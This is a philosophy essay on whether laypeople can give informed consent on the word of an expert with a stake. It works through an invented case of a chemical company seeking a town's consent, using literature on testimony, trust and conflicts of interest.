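# Relying on experts who have a stake: can trust make consent informed?

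## The problem: the party asking for consent is also the source of the facts

Informed consent is permission from someone who knows what they are agreeing to. Doctors need it before they operate and researchers before they run trials on people, and the same idea comes up wherever one party wants to expose another to a danger. Often the party asking for permission is the only one that knows much about the danger, so the person deciding must either take its word or decide without that knowledge. Two branches of philosophy bear on this situation. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, covers when it is reasonable to believe what other people say, and the ethics of consent covers what must be true of a person's agreement for it to make a moral difference.

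An invented example, the plant case, brings the two together. A company wants to open a chemical plant beside a town. It has run such plants for years, and it keeps private the only records of how often their tanks and valves fail. It tells the residents that the danger is slight and asks for their consent. If they agree, it makes money. The residents cannot check the company's claim because they cannot see the records, and few people in the town could interpret them anyway. The company is a risk-imposer, a party whose activity exposes others to a risk. It is also an interested expert, someone who knows much more than the hearer about a question and has a stake in what the hearer concludes.

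Whether the residents can reasonably believe the company is a separate question from whether their consent is informed if they agree on its word. A resident could reasonably believe that the danger is slight and still have no idea what might leak or how far it would drift, which is a weak basis for consent. Another resident might follow every slide of a long presentation and have no good reason to believe any of it.

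### Believing on someone's word

In philosophy, testimony is any statement that a speaker puts forward as true and that a hearer may believe because the speaker made it. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence is having to rely on another person's knowledge because one cannot gather or assess the evidence oneself.

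Hardwig's account of how such beliefs can be rational runs on a single formula. Call the expert A, the layperson B and the claim *p*. B may believe *p* if

> B has good grounds for thinking that A has good grounds for thinking that *p* is true.

In the plant case, B is a resident, A is the company and *p* is "the danger is slight". B's reason for believing *p* is that A has carried out the long, systematic inquiry the question needs. Hardwig holds that this can make B's belief rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He argues that the alternative is absurd, because in any complex society far more is known than one person can learn. If belief on authority were irrational, most beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society found out more.

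Hardwig also claims, oddly as it may sound, that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all. In his view, learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for *p*, and a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has looked. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and argues that B's good reason to think A has good reason is itself evidence for B. Almassi's description seems more natural, since learning that a competent person has checked something makes it more sensible to expect it to be true. The choice between the two views makes little difference to the plant case. Hardwig grants that B can have good reasons to believe something false, even when A's own reasons are bad. The residents could therefore be reasonable in believing the company even if it had misread its records, and the situation would look the same to them.

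The argument so far shows only that deferring to an expert is permissible, but Hardwig also argues that it is often *more* rational than thinking the matter through. Under the opposing ideal, which he finds in Kant's maxim to think for oneself, a layperson who cannot check an expert should study the subject until they can. A talented layperson might manage this for a given expert, but anyone who tried it on every subject would end up with crude, untested opinions based on a fraction of what the specialists know. Hardwig says that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and make their own diagnosis, because it would be worse than either doctor's.

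A careful layperson, B, can ask other experts about the first expert, A, as patients do when they ask around about local cardiologists. This helps B choose experts better, but B still depends on them, and now also relies on a second expert, C, to vouch for A. B can also raise objections. But only people with A's training can tell whether an objection is any good, so B must in the end let A judge it, even if it still seems good to B.

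Experts depend on others in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the paper's authors would not have known how a given number in it was produced. The chemical company manager who addresses the town meeting has probably not examined the valve records either, and is passing on what the engineers reported.

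The residents are in B's place, but they have no C to consult because nobody outside the company has seen the records. If a resident objects that the tanks are too close to the river, only the company is competent to judge that objection to its own plan. Hardwig's argument assumes that the expert who is speaking is backed by a community of experts, but here everyone in that community works for the company.

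Hardwig allows what he calls an important exception. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert on the ground that the expert is not disinterested, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that these charges matter more when they come from laypeople than from fellow experts, because fellow experts can test a biased colleague's arguments, while laypeople can only accept them or not. The plant case clearly falls under this exception. Hardwig does not try to answer the hard question of how much a stake should reduce trust in an expert's word.

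In a later paper (1991), Hardwig wrote that trust of this sort has to be "at least partially blind", and then dropped the qualifier and called it blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to the word. Hardwig wanted to justify a layperson's reliance on experts, and it is hard to see how blind reliance could be rationally justified. Goldman points out that hearers usually know something about the speaker, and that this can make an enormous difference. In one example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car, and believes the descriptions. The driver then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The driver has learned nothing about the cars but no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions. "Partially blind" is perhaps still a fair description of the residents, who cannot see the failure data but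 know who is talking and what that party wants.

Philosophers also disagree about how much a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default unless there is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the support for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the standard problem cases for both views. A traveller in a foreign country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer, but reductionism makes it hard to explain why. A reader who comes across an anonymous blog has no particular reason to doubt it, so non-reductionism seems to permit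 believing it, which looks gullible. Some philosophers combine the two views, for instance by requiring positive reasons of adults but not of small children. The entry counts Hardwig as a non-reductionist, which is a little surprising because his formula requires B to have good reasons to trust A. But B may get those reasons from other experts, whereas a reductionist would require reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony.

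The dispute matters less in the plant case than one might expect. The default rule applies mainly to exchanges where the speaker has little motive to mislead, such as telling somebody the time. An earlier entry under the same title, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), distinguishes these from controversial or self-serving assertions, which give the hearer special reason for doubt. A non-reductionist therefore cannot simply accept the company's statement. A reductionist has to find positive reasons for thinking the company reliable, and the most useful evidence is in the company's private files.

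### What consent does, and what it needs

Suppose the residents believe the company and agree. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. The act then no longer wrongs the person who consented. For example, a surgeon's cut is treatment if the patient has given valid consent, but a serious wrong if the patient has not given permission.

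If each resident has a right not to face the plant's dangers without agreeing to them, and a resident's consent is invalid, the company has wronged that resident from the day the plant opened, even if nothing ever leaks. If the consent is valid and a tank later bursts through no negligence, the resident has been harmed but cannot complain of having been exposed to the danger. Consent also shifts responsibility. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) describe the consenting person as authorising the act, which means giving permission for it and taking on some of the responsibility for what follows. They distinguish this from mere assent. A patient who gives in to a doctor's order has gone along with the treatment without authorising it, and the same would be true of a resident who signs because the plant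 seems certain to be built anyway.

Writers on the subject usually break informed consent into five elements:

- capacity (also called competence): the person is able to make the decision;
- voluntariness: nobody forces or controls the choice;
- disclosure: the party seeking consent provides the relevant information;
- understanding: the person grasps it;
- the act of consenting itself.

Faden and Beauchamp report wide agreement on this list but warn against treating it as a definition. It grew out of medical convention and malpractice law, and they think it gives disclosure too much prominence. A physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and can give well-informed consent without any disclosure. Whether disclosure and understanding are both necessary, and how much of each, remains in dispute. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish consent as a person's own authorisation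 from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees after long discussion to give a kidney to her badly injured twin, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Carol has authorised the operation in every sense that matters to her autonomy, but her consent has no legal effect. The reverse happens when a hospital collects a signature from someone who has not decided anything. Valid consent in Dougherty's sense is a moral matter, so a company may have all its permits and still lack it.

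Three of the five elements pose no difficulty in the plant case. The residents are competent adults, nobody is threatening them, and they can vote or sign. Disclosure and understanding are harder, because everything the residents could learn about the danger comes from the company, and only the company knows what it has left out. Lying would spoil the disclosure, but none of the five elements concerns whether the person has good reason to believe what they hear. In a hospital this omission can go unnoticed, because patients usually have some reason to believe their doctors.

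### The doctor as the source

Informed consent in medicine grew out of distrust of doctors, or at least reduced trust in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the doctrine replaced an older ethos over the twentieth century, in which the doctor was assumed to know best and the patient went along. The patient now makes the decision, but most of the facts still come from the doctor, who has usually also recommended the treatment.

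The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a leading American decision on what doctors must disclose, shows what can go wrong. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with severe back pain, was about to have spinal surgery. His mother asked the surgeon, William Spence, by telephone whether the operation was serious. "Not anymore than any other operation," Spence replied. The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The cause remained in dispute. At trial Spence testified that about one per cent of such operations could be expected to result in paralysis even without an accident like the fall, which he called "a very slight possibility". He had not mentioned the risk because he thought that doing so might deter patients from surgery they needed or harm them psychologically.

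The trial judge had directed verdicts for Spence and the hospital. The appeals court reversed and ordered a new trial. It reasoned from epistemic dependence, though it did not use the term. It said that the average patient knows little medicine and ordinarily can turn only to the physician for the information needed for an intelligent decision. The court called this dependence "well-nigh abject" and derived from it the physician's duty to disclose the options and their dangers.

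Like the company, Spence wanted a particular answer, had the relevant facts, and gave a reassurance that left out the number behind it. His motive was much better, since by his own account he was thinking of the patient's health. A doctor also owes a patient a kind of loyalty that parties to a business deal do not owe each other, and the court relied on that. These are reasons to call the medical version of the problem mild. It becomes more serious as the doctor's interests diverge from the patient's, for example when a physician recruits patients into a study the physician is running. According to the Stanford entry, the need for robust consent tends to grow the more conflicts of interest and the less supervision a practitioner has.

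The medical problem is also mild because other surgeons have the same knowledge. Mrs Canterbury could in principle have telephoned a second neurosurgeon, who would probably have known about the one per cent risk. Even if the residents hired the best chemical engineer in the country, the engineer would have to start by asking the company for its records.

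## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the paper that opened the modern philosophical discussion of trust, Annette Baier uses a story about Immanuel Kant to distinguish trust from reliance. Kant is said to have taken his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had promised them nothing. Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way. Trust is reliance on a person or body that can betray us, not only disappoint us.

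In the *Introduction* to a collection on trust and knowledge, Dormandy (2020) explains the difference through two kinds of expectation. A woman may expect *that* her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does when she has worked late, without expecting it *of* him, since it is her turn. On another night, when it is his turn, she expects it *of* him but does not expect *that* he will do it, because he often forgets. Kant's neighbours expected *that* he would walk past, but did not expect it *of* him.

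People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. In one of Baier's examples, somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but anxiously. Similarly, in the plant case, everyone in the town would rely on the plant's valves once it was running, including the people who voted against it.

### What trust adds to reliance

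Baier thinks trust differs from other forms of reliance because it depends on the other party's goodwill, rather than on their habits, fears or other motives compatible with wishing one harm. Comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all rely on how people will react, but they do not trust those people. One person also trusts another *with* something, such as a child or a secret, and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has exceeded that discretion and acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intention.

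On this account, the residents would be trusting the company with their health and giving it wide discretion, for instance over when to replace a worn valve or which leaks are worth mentioning. The company's goodwill towards them may be limited, like that of the shopkeeper in Baier's example. His customers may rely on his concern for profits to make him guard against poisoners, and may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not interfere with his profits. The company's managers may likewise sincerely wish the town well, but not enough to pay for a new tank.

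Many philosophers have since rejected the idea that trust requires goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for the doctor's professionalism. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* counts this among the notable counterexamples to Baier. Similarly, a resident could believe that the company's engineers have no feelings about the town and still trust them to do their work properly.

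The political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require goodwill. On this account, called encapsulated interest, I trust you when I think you have reasons of your own to treat my interests as part of yours. The company may want permits for plants in other towns, and a disaster here would make them hard to get. It would then have a selfish reason to protect the residents' health, and the residents could see that reason without knowing anything about the managers' characters.

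Dormandy objects that encapsulated interest describes mere reliance. When a buyer pulls out of a house sale at the last minute, the seller may be annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed, because each side was only pursuing its own interests. A failure could be a betrayal if someone had adopted another person's interests out of care for them. But Dormandy argues that the moral expectations would then come from the care, so encapsulated interest has not explained them.

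Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, reports Karen Frost-Arnold's argument that scientists in research teams cannot trust each other purely because cheating would be against their colleagues' interests. That would work only if someone detected cheating every time and punished it effectively. Peer reviewers check whether a paper is original and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the work, and universities and journal editors can enforce discipline only locally. Junior scientists therefore look for signs of good character in the people they might work with.

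By the same argument, Hardin's account gives the residents a fairly good reason to rely on the company to prevent obvious accidents, but a much weaker reason to rely on it to prevent hidden ones. The company could not hide a burst tank, so its interest in preventing one is close to the town's. But a slow seep into the groundwater might make people ill over twenty years without anyone tracing it to the plant, and the company keeps the records that would help to trace it.

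Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with her example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who plans to eat the leftovers is only relying on the person, who has made no commitment to provide them. If the person promises to bring lunch for both of them, the colleague can trust them to do it and has grounds for complaint if they don't.

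When the company told the town that "the danger is slight", it committed itself at least to the truth of that claim. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, argues that experts who address the public by telling or advising them invite their trust and take on a commitment to the truth of their claims, so that blame is appropriate if they fail. A scientist who works in a laboratory and never speaks to the public has not invited trust in this way. Likewise, if a company built on its own land and said nothing, its neighbours could at most rely on it, not trust it. But "the danger is slight" describes the plant as it is now. Unless the company also agreed to keep the danger slight for the next thirty years, a resident who hears the sentence as a promise is trusting the company to do something it never agreed to do.

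Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts the core of Hawley's account but thinks it needs to include a motive, because people can meet commitments by accident. Suppose a friend promises to join you at the pub, forgets, then makes the same promise to someone else in your group and turns up. You could have relied on her being there, but her arrival is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett therefore says that trust involves confidence that the commitment will motivate the other party. Similarly, a company that promised to keep its tanks sound would have kept its word by luck if they stayed sound only because sales collapsed and the tanks stood empty.

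Nguyen starts with a different kind of case, such as climbers who trust their ropes and walkers who trust the ground. Ropes have neither goodwill nor commitments. Nguyen defines this kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope is disposed both to accept immediately that it will hold and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. Strong enough reasons can still make the climber reconsider, but the climber disregards minor ones that would count against the belief in an open inquiry. Nguyen noticed this kind of trust after another driver lost control and hit him head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's intentions, but he could no longer put the matter out of his mind. Nguyen thinks people need this trust because their attention is limited. He accepts that it makes them vulnerable, since they take on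 a trusted source's errors without questioning them. He offers it as one form of trust alongside the kind that Baier and Hawley describe.

A resident who reads the company's annual safety letter and files it unquestioningly trusts the company in Nguyen's sense. This holds whether the attitude comes from years of good evidence or just from being tired of the subject, because Nguyen separates what trust is from how somebody came to it. Oddly, residents at the town meeting who are still weighing whether to believe the company do not yet trust it in this sense, even if they go on to vote for the plant. Nguyen similarly regards the "trust falls" of management courses, in which people let themselves drop into their colleagues' arms, as exercises for people who are still learning to trust.

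Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, rejects the search for an extra ingredient and treats trust as a primitive stance that must exist before anyone can form justified beliefs. This stance is directed at one's senses and surroundings as well as at people. The account is plausible for small children but less helpful for adults deciding whether to trust a company they have just met.

Hawley's account with Bennett's amendment seems the most useful for the plant case. It explains why a false assurance would wrong the residents as well as disappoint them, without requiring them to believe that the company is fond of them. Hardin's considerations still matter as evidence of whether the company will keep a commitment, because it is more likely to do so when breaking the commitment would be expensive.

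### Placing trust well

The accounts of trust based on goodwill, interest, commitment and the unquestioning attitude all concern the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party. A trustworthy party is competent, honest and committed in the relevant matter, whether or not anyone trusts it. A whole town can therefore suspect a trustworthy company or completely trust an untrustworthy one.

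This is why O'Neill, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, criticised the common call to rebuild public trust. More trust is no improvement if it goes to people who will abuse it. The sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest. O'Neill names competence, honesty and reliability as the marks to look for. We have to judge trustworthiness for a particular task. As Nguyen remarks, trusting a doctor with medicine does not mean trusting the doctor to play jazz.

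A company can lack competence, honesty or reliability while having the other two. An honest company might misread its own valve data. A competent one might run its plant well but distort the figures it gives the town. One that is both honest and competent might neglect maintenance whenever money is short. All three could tell residents the same thing, that "the danger is slight". If a company responded to residents' doubts with open days and a new stand for the football club, they might well trust it more, but it would be no more competent, honest or reliable than before. Residents can also wrongly distrust a trustworthy company, and if they turn it away, the town loses the jobs for nothing.

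Regular behaviour is evidence of trustworthiness only where the person has an obligation or commitment to behave that way. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley describes a headteacher at the school next door who sends the children out at midday, noisily enough to remind Hawley to take a lunch break. If the headteacher kept them indoors one day, that would not be evidence about the headteacher's trustworthiness. A company that has never missed a dividend is reliable in paying dividends, but that record is not evidence about its valves.

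Trusting someone who is not yet trustworthy can occasionally make sense. Dormandy discusses a father who leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for the weekend, though he half expects her to wreck it, because he hopes that being trusted will make her more trustworthy. A town has little reason to trust a chemical company for the same purpose. Residents would be risking their health rather than their furniture, and they don't have a parent's reasons for wanting to improve the company.

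### Trust that survives being explained

Trust can be morally flawed even when it is stable and both parties behave sensibly. In Baier's example, a husband leaves the children in his wife's care, confident in her because she would lose her income, and perhaps the children, if she crossed him. The wife may keep his goodwill by hiding the times she does cross him. Baier calls this arrangement morally rotten, though it could last for decades. She proposes that a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance.

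Love usually passes this test, and so does professional pride. A nurse who learns that her patients are counting on her pride in her work will probably take more care. Fear, ignorance and gullibility usually fail. For example, a person who finds out that someone is counting on their ignorance has a reason to start asking questions.

Now suppose the company's managers know that valves at two of its older plants failed more often than the designers predicted. They still think the danger is slight, and they may be right. They do not lie, but they expect that the failure counts would alarm people, so they plan the town meeting on the assumption that nobody will ask for them. Then a resident finds a memo that reads "they won't ask about the valves". Somebody will certainly ask at the next meeting. The company was relying on the residents not knowing what to ask, and it cannot do that once they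 have seen the memo. The trust therefore fails Baier's test, even if the plant is as safe as the managers believe.

The residents' silence is not what is wrong in this case. Suppose a company in another town also expects few questions, but because the residents have jobs and families and an independent inspector already checks the valve records for them. If the company explained this in a leaflet sent to every house, most people would read it and still not ask questions. Both towns trust in Nguyen's sense, since both have stopped questioning. Under Baier's test, they differ in what would happen if the residents learned why their silence was convenient.

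The test also applies to what the residents rely on in the company. If the company learns that they are counting on its fear of lawsuits, it may make itself harder to sue, for instance by keeping fewer records. The residents' side would then fail Baier's test as well. That seems harsh, but she allows exceptions. Fear is a proper part of trusting fellow citizens not to commit open crimes, and everyone knows that it is. Published fines for leaks are probably a similar exception, because they deter the company only if it knows about them.

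Baier makes a similar allowance for ignorance. People who trust security officers to protect the country accept that the officers know things they do not, and they need not be disturbed to learn that the officers count on this. The company might claim the same allowance for its trade secrets. This claim seems fair for the recipe of a catalyst, which the residents do not need to know, but much less convincing for the failure rate of the tanks, which is a large part of the danger they would be accepting.

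Baier acknowledges that her test has weaknesses. It assumes that people have enough self-respect to resent being used, and if they do not, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" could pass. A town with no other employer might read the memo about the valves without resentment. The test also covers only two parties at a time and leaves out the wider network of people each of them trusts or distrusts. Applying the test can also damage trust, which Baier compares to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots examined, even if they were healthy. She suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. A town that is hearing about a danger from the party that will profit from it could reasonably think it meets that condition.

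### Whether a company can be trusted or only relied on

So far we have treated the company as if it were a person. Hawley notes that Baier later said her account of trust between people could not easily cover organisations. Hawley asks what we would lose if, when talking about groups, we stopped distinguishing trust from reliance and spoke only of how reliable they are. She argues that we would lose little.

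Some philosophers hold that a person who tells you something gives you an assurance, and that this assurance is a reason to believe them beyond the evidence that they are usually right. Richard Moran bases this view on the fact that speakers freely choose their words and take responsibility for them. Hawley doubts that the view extends to groups, because an organisation's statements come out of its internal mechanisms, and a hearer can simply ask whether those mechanisms tend to produce true statements. Refusing to take a friend's word can be an insult, but refusing to take a company's word insults, at most, particular people who work there.

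Blame seems harder to do without, since angry people speak of companies as having betrayed them. Hawley thinks such feelings towards a group are misplaced if groups can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, but that they can properly be directed at individuals involved. She compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The machine's designers, operators and maintenance staff can all be answerable for the reading's accuracy, though none of them asserts it. Victims can resent such people without knowing who they are, just as a householder can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. Hawley leaves open whether groups can be trustworthy, but concludes that those who think they can be must show why the idea is needed.

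She argues that a spokesperson is responsible for speaking for the group properly, but not for vouching for the truth of what the group says. The manager on the platform at the town meeting has therefore not vouched for the claim that the danger is slight, and neither have the engineers, who only supplied figures. If the company is to be treated as a machine, it has not vouched for the claim either, and her view has the awkward result that nobody has vouched for the assurance the residents received.

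Bennett's reply to Hawley uses a case very close to this one. People in a town hear rumours that a factory is polluting the water. They could test the waste water themselves, study the evidence the company has filed with the regulator, or trust the company's public statements. The waste water reveals something the company did not intend to communicate, whereas the company chose the words of its public statements and could have chosen them to mislead. A gauge may give a wrong reading because it is faulty, but a company may misstate a reading to win a permit. Hawley could answer that people can rig a gauge, and that the residents should then blame whoever rigged it. This is a fair answer about blame, but in giving it Hawley would concede that the residents have to consider what somebody wanted them to believe.

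Bennett then argues that organisations can do what trust requires. They can take on commitments, as they do when they sign a contract, act on those commitments, and respond to reasons that others give them. Trust in an organisation is also not always trust in its members. Someone may stay confident in an institution after its entire staff has changed, or admire every employee of a large bureaucracy and still expect it to fail because of how it is organised.

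Bennett concedes much of Hawley's point about resentment, though. Many people were furious with BP itself after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which its negligence killed 11 workers. But a corporation cannot feel the pain of those it has harmed, and cutting corners for profit is not a personal slight against anyone. Bennett leaves the matter open, noting that other philosophers have cited evidence that people in Britain are commonly angry with banks, not only with bankers. His own distinction between trust and reliance does not depend on resentment. To trust an organisation is to be confident in its commitments and its ability to act on them, while to rely on it is only to predict what it will do. Bennett's example of reliance without trust is someone who disapproves of drug companies that care only about profit, but who counts on the profit motive to produce a Covid vaccine quickly.

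The story about Kant was meant to show that trust is linked to betrayal, and Bennett's solution loosens that link. In the plant case we can probably keep it. The company made its statement to these residents to get something from them, and so took on a commitment to them in particular. If the statement was dishonest, the residents have been wronged, and they can say so whether their complaint is properly against the company or against the managers who approved the wording. So it makes sense to speak of trusting the company.

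Hawley's machine is still a good guide to what the residents should look into. A company's honesty depends heavily on its procedures, including who counts the valve failures and whether the count must go through someone whose bonus depends on the plant before it reaches the town meeting.

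## Whether the word of an expert with a stake can justify belief

Hardwig left open how much a stake should lower trust in an expert's word. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, defines interested experts as members of a group that meets three conditions. Its members are unusually good at answering some set of questions. They are likely to have preferences, interests or values that set them apart from the wider community. And neither morality nor reason clearly requires everyone else to share those values. One example is Doctor Brantley, a lung specialist who began to campaign for stricter regulation of cigarettes after years of treating cancer patients. A jury in a smoking case would benefit from having her on it, but her convictions might affect how she filtered the evidence.

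Guerrero distinguishes narrow from broad interests. People have a narrow interest in an outcome if they want it because they expect it to improve their own wealth or health, or that of close friends and family. Their interest is broad if they want the outcome because they think it will be better for others, such as their nation or all future people. The company's interest in the plant is mostly narrow. One of its engineers might also have a broad interest, because the plant will make a chemical that purifies drinking water. This alone is no reason to trust her more, since she still wants the residents to say yes and may feel more comfortable rounding a number down because the cause is good. Guerrero adds that people can deceive themselves and adopt a broad interest because it suits their narrow one.

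Interested experts are less of a problem when they want different things. Guerrero's examples include Sarah Brady, who became an advocate of gun control after an assassination attempt left her husband paralysed, and Joseph Hunter, a skilled gun owner who opposes it. A layperson who listened to both could expect each to bring up what the other left out. Guerrero considers the problem "most acute" when everyone with the relevant expertise has an interest and all the interests favour the same conclusion. Nobody who understands the evidence then has a motive to mention the parts that count against that conclusion, and the experts' agreement means little because they would have reason to agree even if it were false. The plant case is like this because everyone who has seen the valve records works for the company.

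### Why the bare word is not enough

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, an earlier chapter, Guerrero calls situations like the town meeting "strategic expertise contexts". In these situations, both sides know that one knows much less than the other, and the gap comes from a difference in expertise. The expert's interests also diverge somewhat from the layperson's, in a way that gives the layperson at least some reason not to trust the expert completely. Patients and doctors are often in this position, as are voters and politicians.

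Philosophers of testimony usually start from simpler cases, such as a stranger giving directions, and hope the lessons carry over to experts with a stake. Guerrero argues that they do not. The default rule does not apply to what such experts say, or to any other self-serving assertion. To apply it to them, one would first have to show that they usually tell the truth, which Guerrero thinks would be very hard.

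Guerrero's argument about knowledge concerns a principle that many philosophers accept, that if a speaker knows something and says it, a hearer who believes it on that basis comes to know it too. One defence of this principle is that people should assert only what they know, and generally do. But speakers with something to gain often assert things that they merely hope are true, or that they know to be only part of the truth. Guerrero then appeals to the safety condition, under which a person knows *p* only if they could not easily have believed *p* falsely. Suppose the company does know that the danger is slight, and a resident believes it. A company with worse valves could have used the same words, and the resident, unable to tell the two companies apart, would have believed it as well. The resident could easily have been wrong, and therefore does not know that the danger is slight.

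This last step depends on which alternatives count as easy possibilities. Guerrero concedes in a note that on some versions of the safety condition it may be enough that the hearer is in fact dealing with a good expert, even if the hearer cannot tell, but he doubts that such a hearer deserves to be credited with knowledge. In the plant case, the safety of the resident's belief depends partly on what the manager would have said if the company's records had been bad. If the company's procedures would have kept the manager from saying "the danger is slight", the belief is fairly safe. If the manager would have said it regardless, the belief is safe only if the records could not easily have been bad, and the manager's assurance does not make it any safer. A resident who cannot tell which sort of company this is still lacks a good reason for the belief, even if it is safe.

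Guerrero's conclusion applies to bare testimony, meaning testimony that the hearer does nothing to investigate. Belief can be justified if the hearer looks into the source first. He lists four questions that a layperson might need to answer:

1. Is this person an expert in the field?
2. Is this person more of an expert than some other supposed expert?
3. Does the expert believe that this statement is the truest thing they can say on the matter?
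4. Is this particular statement likely to be accurate?

The residents can probably answer yes to the first question, since the company has run such plants for years. The second arises only if there is another expert. The third and fourth are harder, and a good answer to the third does not settle the fourth. Müller (2022) points out in *Epistemic Dependence, Cognitive Irrationality, and Epistemic Conflicts of Interests* that people are disposed to form and pass on beliefs that are false but useful. The company's engineers might sincerely believe a wrong figure because they wanted it to be right.

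### A conflict of interest as a defeater

McBrayer (2024), in *Caveat Auditor*, argues that a speaker's conflicts of interest matter far more to trust than the speaker's authority. Brecka (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*, explains the argument with McBrayer's example of a used-car salesman. The salesman wants the highest price he can get, the customer wants to know the car's condition, and the salesman may do better if the customer doesn't find out. A customer who realises this has a defeater for beliefs based on the salesman's word and should trust him less.

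McBrayer's rule also implies that hearers should trust a speaker more when the speaker's incentives favour telling them the truth, so a stake is not a problem in itself. The company has good reason to want residents to recognise its emergency siren, so they can believe its leaflet about the siren even if they doubt its leaflet about the valves.

McBrayer also argues that expertise makes a conflict of interest worse, because experts are better equipped to deceive. This seems right but incomplete, since a salesman who knew nothing about brakes could not tell the customer anything useful about them even if he were honest. Guerrero gives a more balanced description, in which expertise improves testimony in one way and makes it riskier in another. Because the company knows so much, an honest answer would be more useful to the residents, but a dishonest one would also be harder for them to spot.

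Brecka agrees that conflicts of interest matter but asks when they oblige a hearer to lower their trust. He distinguishes psychological defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that a person has, from normative defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that a person ought to have, whether or not they have noticed them. McBrayer holds that believing a speaker has a conflict of interest is enough to create a defeater. A conspiracy theorist who thinks the government is hiding something therefore has a reason to doubt what officials say, and in McBrayer's view the mistake was believing the conspiracy theory in the first place. Brecka tentatively proposes a stricter rule, under which hearers must lower their trust because of a conflict of interest if and only if they are in a position to know that the conflict exists.

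He tests the rule on four versions of a case in which a man at a used-car lot tells you that a car has good brakes. In *Not a Salesperson*, the man wears the lot's hat and shirt and calls himself "something of a salesman", but has no stake in the sale. Because there is no conflict of interest for you to know about, the rule does not require you to trust him less, although nobody could blame you if you did. In the second version, *Not a Salesperson\**, the man again has no stake, and nothing about him suggests that he does, but you take him for a salesman by pure reflex. Trusting him less would be irrational, and you would have no excuse.

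In *Missed Salesperson*, the man is a salesman and looks like one, but you decide that he is a helpful passer-by because you want to see the best in people. You ought to lower your trust, and your good nature does not excuse you. In *Missed Salesperson\**, he is a salesman but gives no sign of it. Brecka says that you ought to lower your trust here too, although your misleading evidence excuses you if you don't. This verdict fits his rule badly, because someone with no evidence of a conflict hardly seems in a position to know about it. Brecka allows in a footnote that we might prefer to say that you are not in a position to know, in which case you would not be required to lower your trust.

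McBrayer's rule and Brecka's give the same result in the plant case. The residents believe the company has a stake, and they are clearly in a position to know it. A resident who hasn't noticed the stake is like the hearer in *Missed Salesperson*.

Brecka also has a moral worry, and he quotes Elizabeth Anscombe: "It is an insult and may be an injury not to be believed." He argues that when we trust people less because of what they stand to gain, we at least implicitly accuse them of speaking from that motive and not from the evidence. A. K. Flowerree calls this kind of explanation psychologizing. It can damage relationships and shut down honest conversation, and even doing it silently may disrespect the speaker. Flowerree thinks we may do it only when we are in a position to know that the other person is in bad faith, meaning that the reason they give is not the one that moves them. Brecka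 adopts this limit and thinks it fits well with his rule about knowing of the conflict of interest.

The two limits differ more than he suggests. The residents know that the company has a stake, but they do not know that its manager is in bad faith, and perhaps he is not. If Flowerree's limit applied, they would have to believe the manager until they could show that his motives were corrupt. More plausibly, lowering trust need not involve an accusation. A bank that asks every borrower for proof of income does not call any of them a liar. Residents who tell the manager "you're only saying that because they pay you" make a claim about his motives, and may wrong him if he is honest. They make no such claim if they ask to see the records, as they would ask any company, or if they withhold belief without saying anything about why he spoke.

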